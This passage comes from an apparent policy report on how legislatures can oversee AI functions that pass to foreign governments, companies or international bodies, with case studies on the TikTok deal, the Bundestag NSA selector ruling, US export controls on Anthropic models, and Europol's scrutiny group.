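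Retraining is still worth doing. In 2022, ByteDance engineers described a recommendation system that keeps learning from users' behaviour while it runs. If the venture runs such a system and ByteDance has no access to it, the American model will gradually diverge from ByteDance's, and ByteDance won't have a copy. Independence would then depend mostly on the code. If the venture keeps taking ByteDance's improvements, someone has to check each one. The Justice Department told a court in 2024 that TikTok's code had about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them.

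### Whether the deal meets the law

The administration's case rests on a review led by the vice president. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, the review found that American owners would control TikTok and related apps, that the venture would run the algorithm, content moderation and code, that Oracle would store sensitive data, and that monitoring would cover software and data flows. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) adds that ByteDance's stake is under 20%, as the law requires.

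Supporters can also argue that a licence is not cooperation. If ByteDance handed over one copy of the algorithm and the venture alone retrains and runs it, ByteDance plays no part in operating it. The law does not ban licences by name, and it lets the president decide whether a deal complies.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, warned in September 2025 that a licence could mean "ongoing reliance" on a ByteDance algorithm, in a statement carried by MyJoyOnline. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly said in the Associated Press' *Chair of a House committee on China demands urgent White House briefing* (2025) that the law allows no continuing cooperation on the algorithm.

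The business side may be a bigger problem for the deal than the licence. TikTok's existing American companies keep the advertising, e-commerce and marketing operations, according to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026). Those companies serve the same app and users as the venture, and advertising usually depends on data about what people watch. According to Fortune (2026), the arrangement will continue to earn ByteDance meaningful revenue and closely resembles a plan ByteDance proposed years ago.

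On the public facts, the deal seems to meet the 20% rule, and an American majority on the board makes ByteDance less likely to direct the company day to day. It is much harder to see how the deal rules out "any operational relationship". The agreement might contain limits that do so, but the law firm Thompson Hine noted in September 2025 that the framework agreement was not public, and ByteDance had disclosed few details by July 2026.

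The courts have ruled only on whether the law is valid. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, a year before the deal closed. A challenge to the president's finding must be filed in the federal appeals court in Washington within 90 days. Counting from the September order, that period ended on 24 December 2025, about four weeks before the deal closed. If the closing counted as a new finding, the last day was 22 April 2026. A clerk can check the court's docket for a petition filed in either period, but a new one would almost certainly be too late.

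A challenger would also have had to show personal harm, which is difficult here. Users who want the app to stay are not harmed by a finding that lets it stay, and members of Congress generally can't sue over a president's misapplication of a law they passed. Only the attorney general can enforce the ban. Under the September order, the attorney general also represents the government in the framework agreement, so the office that would decide whether to penalise the deal also helps to run it.

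### Congress's questions to the White House and TikTok

On 27 March 2025, before there was a deal, Moolenaar warned at a Capitol Hill event that leaving ByteDance in control would be illegal, according to his committee, the House Select Committee on China. On 26 September, the day after the president signed the order, he called the proposal an important step and asked the White House for an urgent briefing. An Associated Press report carried by PBS described this as the first congressional effort to oversee the negotiations.

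If he got the briefing, it didn't settle much, because when the deal closed four months later he was still asking whether the deal kept China from influencing the algorithm and whether Americans' data was secure. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, called on Congress to investigate, complaining that the White House had given "virtually no details". Markey was not trying to get rid of the app, and his 2025 Senate bill, the *TikTok Transparency and Data Security Act*, would have added a new exemption to the ban.

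In March 2026 another Democratic senator, Mark Warner, wrote to the treasury secretary about a reported $10 billion fee that the new owners were paying the government for its approval. Warner called the process "opaque, uncompetitive, and ad hoc", according to *Ex-Reps Crowley, Denham Handle 'New' TikTok* (O'Dwyer's, 2026). If the fee was reported correctly, the government had a financial interest in its own finding. The appropriations committees could ask which law allowed the payment and where the money went.

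That month the venture also hired two former members of Congress to lobby on subjects including the security of its algorithm. Its executives had not yet answered questions in public. In July a congressional aide announced that Will Farrell, the venture's chief security officer, would testify before Moolenaar's committee on 15 September. *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House*, a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, said he would have been the first executive of the American company to testify publicly to the House since the deal.

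Farrell did not appear. Moolenaar says in the House Select Committee on China's *TikTok Breaks Commitment to Publicly Answer Questions* (2026), a statement of 3 September, that the company withdrew after five months of negotiation. The same day, the committee published extracts from a Bloomberg interview in *TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions* (2026), which dates the withdrawal to 27 August. According to Moolenaar, the company said that after Meta's settlement with state attorneys general it could not answer questions on child safety, and he replied that the session was never about children.

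A company facing lawsuits has good reason to keep its executives from publicly discussing the subject of those lawsuits, and the committee could have offered in writing to exclude that subject. But Moolenaar told Bloomberg that he didn't know whether the order to withdraw had come from the American venture or from ByteDance. The source of the order bears on who has control, and the venture's records should show it. The committee should ask who made the decision, who advised on it, and whether anyone at ByteDance saw the invitation.

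News reports called the September event testimony or a hearing, but the committee called it a roundtable. Companies attend a roundtable voluntarily, so TikTok could withdraw without breaking any order, and witnesses normally don't take an oath. The committee can issue subpoenas, as it did to three Chinese telecoms companies in 2025.

Farrell is now due to appear at a public roundtable on 15 December, 327 days after the deal closed. The date comes from the news site The Information, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*TikTok participera à une réunion de la Chambre des représentants américaine*). Farrell's job makes him a good witness on code, access and data, but he may know less about the licence or ByteDance's revenue. The committee should therefore ask for the licence beforehand and put questions on both to Adam Presser, the venture's chief executive.

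If the company withdraws again, the committee could ask for a closed, transcribed interview. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to give one to this committee and two others on 1 December (Hendrix, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Faces Capitol Hill*). The public would not hear the answers immediately, but members would have a record to compare with later statements.

### What Congress kept and what it left to the president

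The TikTok law requires the president to inform Congress in two situations. Before using a single extension of up to 90 days, the president had to certify to Congress that a buyer's plan existed, that there was evidence of significant progress, and that binding agreements were in place. At least 30 days before adding another company's app to the ban, the president must publish a notice and send Congress a public report with a classified annex and a description of what the owner would have to sell.

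The law lets the president take TikTok off the banned list without reporting the divestiture finding to Congress or sending members the agreement or the agencies' analysis. It also doesn't require the president to report afterwards on whether the deal is working. Congress included reporting duties in another part of the same public law, which covers Russian state assets that the United States seizes to help Ukraine.

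| Congress's powers | Money from seized Russian assets | TikTok deal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision takes effect | 15 days before money leaves the fund | None |
| Joint resolution to stop it | Yes, within the 15 days | No special procedure |
| Regular reports | Every 180 days | None |
| Audits that reach Congress | Congress's audit office reviews audits of any international compensation fund | None |

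Congress had reasons to trust the president with the TikTok finding, since the agencies had the classified intelligence and buyers might not have bid if Congress could overturn a sale. But a duty to show the committees the agreement in confidence would not have given them a veto, and even a notice-and-wait rule would have added only weeks to a process that ran a year past its deadline.

The president also makes the finding only once, while control can shift with any software update. Congress could amend the law to require the venture to answer the eight questions every year, with evidence, and to report within 15 days if the licence, the auditor or a large shareholder changes. The US Department of Justice's *Foreign Adversary Apps* team is responsible for enforcement, but it works for the attorney general, so the answers should go to the committees as well as to that team.

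Members have little time to do this in the present Congress, which ends on 3 January, 19 days after the roundtable. Democrats then take the majority, so Moolenaar will lose the chair. The committee will lapse unless the new House renews it, and any subpoena it has issued will lapse too. Its top Democrat, Ro Khanna, has tried to repeal the 2024 law and may not want to spend the committee's time on enforcing it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee is permanent and approved the original bill 50 to 0. Moolenaar's staff should give that committee the correspondence with TikTok, the transcript and a list of unanswered questions by the end of December.

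## Following a function into another state

The House Select Committee on China can subpoena TikTok's American managers if they refuse to answer questions, but it has no such power over ByteDance's engineers in Beijing, even if they wrote the code. Committees face the same limit whenever an AI function crosses a border, whether a company sells it, a government lends it or an ally supplies it.

### Where a legislature's powers end

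An executive answers to its own legislature because it needs the legislature to approve its spending, pass its laws and, in a parliamentary system, keep it in office. A foreign government doesn't depend on that legislature for any of this. A committee can invite a foreign official to testify, but if the official declines, only a foreign court could enforce a summons, and it is unlikely to do so.

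Suppose a benefits ministry gives its fraud model to a neighbouring country, whose welfare agency uses it to check people who claim benefits in both countries. Both legislatures then have reason to ask questions, and the committee overseeing the ministry can still examine what its own government did.

| | Legislature of the sending state | Legislature of the receiving state |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to send | Ministers' reasons, legal basis, risk assessment, any export licence | What its own government asked for and promised |
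| Decision to receive | Conditions attached to the model | Legal basis, cost, tests before use, what happens if the supply stops |
| Later use | Reports that the terms require, and what ministers did about them | What its own officials do with the model, subject to secrecy terms |

A legislature's oversight of a model sent to a neighbouring state is weakest once that state is using it. If the neighbour starts using the model to look for critics of its government, members can ask why officials sent it and whether they can withdraw support, but they can't inspect the neighbour's computers and may not hear of the misuse. Before the model leaves, a committee therefore has to ask for reports, audit rights and a way to withdraw.

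Committees in different states can also talk to each other. In the two years to March 2025, the Intelligence and Security Committee held discussions with its counterparts in the Australian parliament and the US Congress. Members could use such meetings to compare what each government had told them about a shared system, though secrecy rules would limit what they could share.

### Originator control

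Intelligence services share information under originator control, also called the third-party rule, which bars the recipient from passing it on without the sender's consent. The rule can also apply to an AI function that moves between states. If an ally supplies a model, or the list of names the model searches for, the ally decides who else may see them, and it may treat the receiving state's parliament as a third party.

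There is a good case for the rule. A service that has recruited a secret source won't share what it learned if a partner might publish it, because the source could die. Partners also give each other abilities they couldn't build alone. The British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, credits its partnerships with a technical capability "far beyond what the UK could afford alone", according to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *International Partnerships* (2023). A state that wants to control its own secrets abroad also has to respect other states' secrets at home.

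A minister who does not want to show a committee something can blame the partner state, and the committee may have no way to check whether that state really objected.

### The Bundestag and the American search terms

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, used to search data from an internet hub in a joint operation with the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA supplied search terms such as phone numbers and email addresses, called selectors. In 2013 the press reported that this surveillance had affected EU offices and people whom the German constitution protects. In March 2014 the Bundestag, the German parliament, set up a committee of inquiry, which asked for the lists of selectors. The government sought American consent to release them, did not get it, and refused the committee's request in writing in June 2015.

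Two opposition groups, the Left and the Greens, sued on the Bundestag's behalf and lost. But in its *Order of 13 October 2016* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court held that the inquiry's right to evidence came from the constitution and in principle covered the lists. A secrecy agreement with an ally could not limit that right on its own, because international agreements rank below the constitution.

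The government won on a different argument. It also has a constitutional duty to protect the country, and it claimed that handing over the lists without consent would damage the cooperation that this protection depends on. The court found the claim plausible, partly because the United States had already taken some steps and had announced that it would take more if Germany released the lists. The court reviews such assessments only lightly in foreign policy.

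The court then weighed the two interests, taking into account that the inquiry had received a good deal of information by other routes. The BND had described how it filtered the selectors and how many it had rejected. At the government's suggestion, the inquiry had also appointed an independent expert, who read the lists and answered its questions. The expert reported types of target, such as German embassies and EU institutions, but did not name individual people or companies. The court did not think this fully satisfied the right to evidence, since the expert was not an arm of the inquiry. But it regarded the names as mainly of general political interest and not essential to oversight.

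That is the least convincing part of the decision, because the inquiry wanted to know whether the BND had helped an ally spy on German interests, and its members could not check the expert's categories without any names. Konstantin von Notz, a Green member of the inquiry, complained in DW's *Court rules out access to NSA's 'selectors' list* that much of the BND's illegal practice would "remain in the dark". In the headline of *Selektoren-Urteil des BVerfG*, von Achenbach and Nešković (2016) accuse the court of dwarfing Parliament. The G 10 commission, which oversees surveillance, had brought its own case for the list. According to Fox News' *Top German court rejects lawmakers' request for NSA targets*, that case failed because the commission lacked the standing to sue.

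The court also let the service that shares the information decide who counts as a third party. The United States counted the inquiry as one, and the German government did not dispute this. A government that accepts an AI system on those terms lets a foreign agency choose which domestic bodies may examine the system. The government would do better to name its oversight committee and audit office as permitted recipients before it signs.

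If it hasn't, a clerk can still use the order. The court described the rule as banning disclosure only without consent, so the receiving government must make reasonable efforts to get consent. The government must also give the committee its reasons and discuss them. The court thought the refusal letter of June 2015 was too vague by itself, and excused it only because officials had explained their position at length in the inquiry's meetings. A clerk who receives a refusal should therefore ask for the clause that requires secrecy, the date of the request for consent and the partner's answer. If the partner refuses consent, the committee can propose its own expert.

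### Germany's new overseer

In May 2020 a different panel of the same court ruled on the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad, after Reporters Without Borders and others complained. The panel declared the BND's monitoring of worldwide internet traffic unconstitutional, according to *BND Act on worldwide mass surveillance*, published by GFF, the German civil-rights group behind the case.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) required independent overseers with their own budget, staff and procedures, and all the powers they need to check the BND. It also required that the third-party rule not obstruct these overseers. The data protection commissioner and the former chair of one oversight body said that secrecy agreements with foreign services had until then restricted their checks in practice.

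A German court can't order the NSA to share anything, so the judges focused on how the overseer should be designed. They said it should work in strict secrecy, separate from Parliament and its political channels, so that no one could use the third-party rule to refuse to cooperate with it. The ruling therefore strengthened oversight of the BND without giving the Bundestag the access it had lost in 2016.

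The Bundestag amended the law on the BND in 2021, and a new Independent Control Council began work in January 2022. Its senior judges check surveillance measures before they start, and a separate administrative arm carries out inspections. The Bundestag's intelligence oversight panel elects the judges and receives regular reports from the council. The oversight panel's access is narrower than the council's, because the law on the panel generally excludes information from foreign services that the government has no right to pass on.

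A similar body could oversee an AI system that allies share. Its inspectors could examine the model, the list of what it searches for and the logs, and tell members whether the system stayed within the law. Members would still be relying on someone else's assessment, as they did in 2016, but a permanent council is in a stronger position than one expert suggested by the government. The council's reports to members should state whether a partner withheld anything.

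### What the British committee found about foreign partners

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine secret partnerships directly. Its December 2023 report was broadly favourable. The committee was satisfied with how the agencies manage their partners, and thought they had become much better at avoiding complicity in the unlawful treatment of detainees, for which it had severely criticised them.

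In its *Press Notice* (2023), the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament found that when the agencies help some foreign partners build up their abilities, they must take great care over what they share and with whom, and be able to withdraw it. An agency can recall its trainers or stop a service, but it can't reliably recall an AI model that a partner has copied onto its own computers.

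According to the report, MI6 and GCHQ consult the foreign secretary when sharing intelligence or running a joint operation involves political or legal risk. Defence Intelligence seldom needs a minister's authorisation. Its chief told the committee that submissions to the defence secretary on international matters were "a relatively rare phenomenon", generally reserved for something novel and contentious. If Defence Intelligence shared an AI tool with a regular partner and officials thought it routine, the minister might never hear of it, so a committee should question officials as well as ministers.

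The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a separate watchdog, writes confidential annexes to its annual reports. Officials gave the Intelligence and Security Committee copies that left out some operations because they were current when the commissioner wrote about them, even though they might since have ended. The committee called this "severely misguided, at best" and asked the prime minister for full copies. A committee that accepts a redaction about an AI system could ask for a date on which officials must reconsider the redaction.

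The committee agreed the scope of the inquiry in October 2019 and published the report just over four years later, on 5 December 2023. There was no committee for eight months after the 2019 election. In October 2020 the heads of the agencies asked it to cut the scope significantly. The committee regarded this as an unacceptable attempt to frustrate its scrutiny and repeated its request, and the agencies supplied the full written evidence in November. The last evidence session was in November 2021, and clearing and publishing the report took another two years.

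The UK government (2024) responded on 22 February and thanked the committee for its positive evaluation. The committee received a further update on the secret recommendations that December. At that pace, a committee would be reporting on AI systems that the agencies had already replaced. It could publish a short interim finding on any system still in use, and publish the full history later.

### Agreements that Parliament never receives

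States often agree to share technology without making a treaty. In Britain this affects Parliament's rights, because the procedure in the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 applies only to treaties. The government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament and wait 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the Commons votes against the treaty, ministers must give their reasons for going ahead and wait another 21 sitting days, during which the Commons can vote again. Members could in principle repeat this and delay a treaty indefinitely.

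The Act covers only written agreements that are binding in international law, between states or between states and international organisations. It doesn't normally cover a memorandum of understanding, because the parties agree that it won't bind them. It also doesn't cover a memorandum with a company, because a company is neither a state nor an international organisation.

The British government has signed AI memoranda with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Cohere and Anthropic. The *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* describes a possible new programme for sharing technical information on models' capabilities and security risks. The signatories call the memorandum voluntary and not legally binding, and the *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* uses the same words.

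Agreements with allies are often memoranda too. In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed by memorandum that their AI safety institutes would work together on testing models. Their Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025, which covers AI, is also a memorandum.

Ministers have legitimate reasons for choosing memoranda. The German court listed several in 2016: talks may be at an early stage, the parties may be testing a new kind of cooperation, or events may be too hard to predict for a firm commitment. All of these reasons apply to AI. But a non-binding memorandum can still shape what officials do for years, and the NSA operation rested partly on one. Ministers can sign a memorandum without a vote, and it may later limit what a parliament gets to see.

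The Rwanda asylum scheme shows how the form of an agreement affects parliamentary scrutiny. The British government first set it out in a memorandum in April 2022, so the 2010 Act did not apply. The House of Lords International Agreements Committee objected that ministers should not be able to make arrangements with such serious consequences for human rights without parliamentary scrutiny. In December 2023, after the Supreme Court ruled the scheme unlawful, the government signed a treaty instead. The treaty went through the 2010 procedure, the committee reported on it, and in January 2024 the Lords voted for a delay. The vote could not stop ratification, but ministers had to defend the treaty in public before ratifying it.

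Committees have mostly asked for more information about memoranda, not a veto over them. The Lords committee has pressed the government to tell Parliament about significant ones. When the OpenAI memorandum came out, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called it "very thin on detail" and asked for guarantees on data security, according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*. In March 2026 an MP asked whether the government had agreed measurable results with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the minister referred the MP to the published texts. The OpenAI text contains no measures of success.

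A workable rule is possible without a new Act. Ministers could send the responsible committee every AI memorandum within, say, two weeks of signing it, with a page listing the functions affected, the information that will pass in each direction, and any secrecy terms. Secret memoranda could go to the Intelligence and Security Committee. Officials should also report when a memorandum leads to a contract, because the contract will contain the binding terms.

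### Checking how a foreign government uses what it received

The United States runs the best-known system for checking exports after delivery. Since 1996, its arms export law has required end-use monitoring, which means checking that foreign buyers keep American equipment secure and use it only for the agreed purposes. The Pentagon monitors sales between governments under a programme called Golden Sentry, and the State Department monitors commercial sales under Blue Lantern. By the time equipment is delivered, Congress's 15 or 30 days to object to the sale have passed, so members depend on these checks.

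Audits have found gaps in US monitoring of military equipment sent abroad. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on sensitive equipment sent to Ukraine that officials had to track by serial number. Inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion total. An overdue inventory doesn't mean that anything has gone missing, and inspectors had good reason not to visit the front. In a June 2022 report on the war in Yemen, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, found that the State Department could not provide evidence that it had investigated any possible unauthorised use of equipment sent to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates.

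Counting equipment is therefore hard in a war, and checking how a partner uses it is harder. British open licences, for example, allow many exports without a separate application for each. According to the UK government, exporters must report each year on how they have used these licences, and officials check the data in compliance audits. These reports and audits cover the exporter's conduct, but not what the customer does with the goods.

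How much a sender can check depends on what it hands over. Counting is almost useless for software. If the United States ships 100 missile launchers and inspectors find 97, they know three are missing. But if it ships one copy of a model and inspectors find that copy, there could still be fifty more elsewhere.

| Export | Can the sender count it? | Can the sender see its use? | Can the sender stop it? |
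|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher | Yes, by serial number | Partly, through visits and evidence from the battlefield | Slowly, by withholding parts and ammunition |
| Copy of a model's weights | No | Only if the receiver hands over its logs | No, though the sender can withhold updates |
| Access to a model on the sender's servers | Yes, by account | Mostly, from the prompts, but not what happens to the answers | Yes, almost at once |

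A sender can mark each copy of the weights with small, distinctive changes, which could identify whose copy leaked but wouldn't reveal how anyone used the model. Running the model on the receiver's own cloud doesn't help much either, because the receiver then controls the logs. The dispute over Claude showed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, even though both were in the same country.

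Monitoring could work for software if the sender hosts it and keeps the logs. If the recipient would get a copy of the model weights, the better question is whether to send them at all. A committee should ask ministers whether they chose hosting or copying, and why. It should also ask for a yearly report on hosted systems, covering what the sender checked, what it found and whether it ended anyone's access.

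### Microsoft and ByteDance

News reports said that Microsoft was in talks to sell AI cloud services to ByteDance and give it access to OpenAI's models. On 18 November 2026, the US House China committee announced that it had requested a bipartisan briefing from Microsoft (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Moolenaar called it unacceptable for a company with crucial Pentagon contracts to supply ByteDance with advanced technology.

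The committee was reacting to a press report about unfinished talks. Congress gets no notice of rented access, so members had no official document to start from. But the committee has more power over the supplier than over the customer, because the supplier is American and the committee can question it and, if necessary, subpoena it.

If the deal goes ahead, Microsoft could log ByteDance's requests and end the service, which would be impossible with chips or copied weights. But Microsoft would be policing its own customer and would lose revenue by cutting ByteDance off. Monitoring also would not address Moolenaar's main objection, that the service itself would help China catch up, because a good model can speed up a competitor's engineering without anybody breaking the terms of use.

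The committee could ask for specific facts at the briefing:

- which models ByteDance could use, and from which countries
- whether the terms would let ByteDance train its own models on the answers
- which records Microsoft would keep, for how long, and who in the US government could see them
- who could suspend the service, and on what grounds

The committee may lapse on 3 January, so Microsoft's answers should also go to a permanent committee. The armed services committees have an obvious interest because Microsoft has Pentagon contracts.

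### When another government switches off a model

The power to cut off a hosted model reassures the sending state's legislature, but it is a risk for the state that depends on the model. The United States used this power in June 2026.

On 12 June the US government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* that the order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using them. The government acted on a partner's claim that it had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the methods simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses. It disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30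 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day.

Parliament could do little about the American decision. When the House of Lords discussed it on 16 June, one peer said that Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to comply. The minister replied that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release and that the government was in touch with Washington. The minister declined to discuss American export decisions when asked whether the United States would lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the weakness, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026).

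That is a fair answer to a question about another government. Peers could have got further by asking about their own. They could have asked which public services had used the two models, how long officials took to switch to something else, and whether Washington warned ministers beforehand. These questions concern decisions in Britain, so the minister would have had to answer them or give a reason for refusing.

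Three weeks later, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026) discussed the episode. The American order came late in the inquiry, which had begun in April 2025 and dealt mainly with health, quantum technology and space. The committee concluded that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for technologies that matter to its economy and security, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026). Onwurah told the Commons that the order had proved the existence of a "kill switch", in a statement reproduced in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

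The government's policy has been to gain leverage by making Britain indispensable in parts of the supply chain, such as AI hardware, without owning all of it. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports that the committee thought the American restrictions exposed the shortcomings of this approach. Leverage takes time to apply, while a model can become unavailable within hours. But the interruption was short, and American customers lost access to the same models. The episode is good evidence that an ally can cut off access without warning, but weak evidence that an ally would single Britain out.

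The committee wanted ministers to define technological sovereignty, identify the main dependencies and explain the balance between domestic capability and reliance on partners. It did not ask the government to build everything at home. An earlier government had created a framework for choosing whether to own a technology, collaborate on it or secure access to it. Onwurah told MPs that the framework was applied at too high a level to guide decisions. A committee could ask departments to apply it to each important AI function and to state how long each function would take to replace.

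Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had objected that publishing a list of technologies that needed British investment would mean "telegraphing our specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors". Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty* reports that the committee thought secrecy was unlikely to hide much from Russia or China but was keeping British companies uninformed. The committee suggested that the government could, if necessary, share the information in confidence with the Intelligence and Security Committee, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). That would be a sensible compromise for details such as which service depends on which model. Companies would still need a public summary, and the Intelligence and Security Committee would need the extra staff it has been promised.

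Lifting the controls did not end the dependence. According to *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US* (The Indian Express, 2026), Anthropic agreed to work with the US government on releasing future models and to tell it about malicious activity. British ministers can say whether they will receive the same warnings, on what terms, and whether those terms would let them share the warnings with a parliamentary committee.

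The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected to such a process as a long-term default. An informal request gives even American legislators less to examine than an export order, because it may have no legal basis to test and no published terms.

The government normally has two months to reply to a select committee report, so this reply was due in early September. By then it had announced that AI strategy would move from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, so a clerk following up the AI recommendations should write there.

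## Following a function into an international body

A government has little say over an AI function after handing it to another state, but if it hands the function to an international body, it usually keeps a seat on the board and a vote on the budget. Its legislature can therefore still question a minister, although the minister shares each decision with dozens of other governments and may have been outvoted.

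The powers a legislature keeps depend heavily on which international body takes on the function. Europol, the EU's police agency, builds and buys AI tools that search data from national police forces. NATO has bought a version of the Maven Smart System for its military headquarters. The EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them.

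| | Europol | NATO | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand documents | A joint group of national and European members, within limits | Allied governments, but no parliament | European Parliament, through the Commission |
| Who can summon officials | The joint group | No parliament | European Parliament can question the Commission |
| Who approves the money | European Parliament and national governments | Allied governments; each parliament votes on its own country's share | European Parliament and national governments |
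| Who audits | European Court of Auditors | International Board of Auditors for NATO | European Court of Auditors |

### Europol's scrutiny group

The EU treaties require the European Parliament to scrutinise Europol together with national parliaments. Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, traces the arrangement to Article 88 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. Article 51 of Europol's regulation puts it into practice by setting up the Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group, whose task is "political monitoring" of Europol's work, including its effects on fundamental rights.

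Each national parliament can send up to four members, who sit with members of the European Parliament's civil liberties committee. The group normally meets twice a year. The committee's chair leads the group jointly with a member from the country that holds the EU's rotating presidency, according to the Staten-Generaal's *Verslag van een interparlementaire conferentie* (2026), a Dutch parliamentary report on one of the meetings.

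Europol's director and the chair of its management board must appear before the group if asked. The group receives annual reports and may request other documents. But the consolidated regulation on Eurlexa (2022) makes document requests subject to the EU's rules on public access, so Europol can rely on the same exceptions it uses to refuse journalists' requests, such as public security. The regulation also gives the European Parliament a separate route to sensitive and classified material, but doesn't extend it to the national members of the group.

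The group can issue recommendations to Europol, but they aren't binding, and the group seems to have rarely used this power. According to a Dutch account of the November 2025 meeting, published on the parliamentary database 1848, the group's leaders were considering introducing "conclusions", more than eight years after the regulation began to apply.

The European Parliament and the Council decide the EU's contribution to Europol's budget. After the year ends, the Parliament votes on discharge, its formal approval of how the director spent the money. The deadline for the 2026 vote is 15 May 2028, so a tool that Europol bought in January 2026 could run for more than two years before the vote. The Court of Auditors examines the accounts, and Europol's contracts must expressly allow the Court to audit contractors too, a right that many national contracts don't give auditors.

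### What the 2022 reform added on AI

Europol tried to build AI before it had clear legal authority to do so. In 2020 and 2021 police forces broke into several encrypted phone networks, and Europol copied the data. Europol planned to build seven machine-learning models to sort the messages from one network, EncroChat, which held more than 60 million exchanges. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for EU bodies, opened a review and sent ten inspectors in September 2021. They found almost no documents on how staff had monitored the models' training, according to Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*. Europol never used the models in its operations.

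The June 2022 reform gave Europol a mandate for research and innovation projects, which include the "development, training, testing and validation of algorithms", according to the definition reproduced by EU Monitor. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, Europol may use personal data in these projects only if it shows that the data are strictly necessary and that synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. It must also assess the risks, inform the data protection supervisor beforehand and have the consent of the country that supplied the data.

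The scrutiny group gained several rights:

- Europol must tell it each year how many research projects it ran, with their purposes, types of personal data, safeguards and results.
- Two of its members may speak at two or more management board meetings a year, without a vote.
- It can take independent advice from a new forum on fundamental rights.

These rights arrived slowly. The group appointed the forum's members in November 2025, more than three years after the reform, and three months later the forum was still settling its working procedures.

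The new annual information also covers only research projects, and a finished product that Europol buys from a company is arguably not one. Europol could therefore replace one of its own tools with a commercial one, and the replacement would not appear in the annual figures. The reform also created a fundamental rights officer inside Europol, whose annual reports go to the management board, so the group has to ask for them.

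Under the reform, national police can't lawfully use a tool merely because Europol developed it. A national committee can therefore ask its own interior minister which law allows the police to use the tool, regardless of what the scrutiny group has learned.

### The group's questions on facial recognition

In March 2020 Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament who sat on the scrutiny group, asked Europol whether it used facial recognition software. Europol (2020) replied two months later and named two programs, one that its own staff had written and one from the company Griffeye, which it had used since 2019 in child abuse investigations.

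Breyer had also asked how often the software was wrong. Europol gave no error rate and answered that trained staff always checked the results. It said its counter-terrorism centre had handled 1,650 requests in 2018 and reported 103 matches to the countries and partners concerned, about one for every 16 requests. These figures don't show how many of the 103 matches pointed to the wrong person or how many suspects the software missed.

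Still, one member had found out the supplier, the date of introduction, the uses and the volume of work by sending a letter. A national parliament could have asked its own police only about the requests they had sent. Europol (2020) answered follow-up questions from Breyer and another member that summer. The reply is among the Danish parliament's papers, so members elsewhere could build on it.

### The four-page report on Europol's AI

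The group did worse when it asked for a detailed report on Europol's AI programme as a whole. It received four pages describing Europol's internal checks in general terms, with no substantive information on the systems themselves. Yet an internal plan from 2023 listed 25 possible models. Journalists obtained several of the rights officer's assessments of individual tools through freedom of information requests, which gave them more detail than the members had.

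Europol argues that publishing its risk assessments could help criminals, but the group's members could have read them in confidence. Europol has also told the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU bodies, that the group's scrutiny already largely provides the accountability that critics want. If Europol relies on that scrutiny, it should give the group more than four pages.

Members would do better to ask about results. In February 2025 Europol's director reported that EU Cares, which automatically forwards American reports of suspected child abuse material to national police, had delivered 780,000 referrals. That figure doesn't show how many were useful. Germany's federal police office, which receives such reports directly from the American source, found that 48.3% of the 205,728 it received in 2024 were not relevant under German criminal law. That percentage doesn't show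 how accurate EU Cares is, and some of the reports may have described conduct that is legal in Germany. But a member could ask every national police force for the same percentage and compare the answers with Europol's.

In the most recent exchange, at the group's November 2026 meeting, Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament, asked the rights officer how he assessed new AI tools. The officer confirmed that Europol consults him before it develops or buys one, but admitted that there was still no framework for assessing the effect on fundamental rights and that real human oversight was getting harder, according to Fakti's *Vigenin*. At its next meeting, the group can ask for the framework and a date for its delivery.

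### The data protection supervisor and the proposed new regulation

Much of what outsiders know about Europol's AI comes from the data protection supervisor, who can suspend data flows, impose fines and order Europol to change how it handles data. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who held the post, told the group in a speech that his office's work complements and supports theirs (Wiewiórowski, 2024). The supervisor can inspect the systems, and the group's members can ask in public why Europol hasn't fixed a problem.

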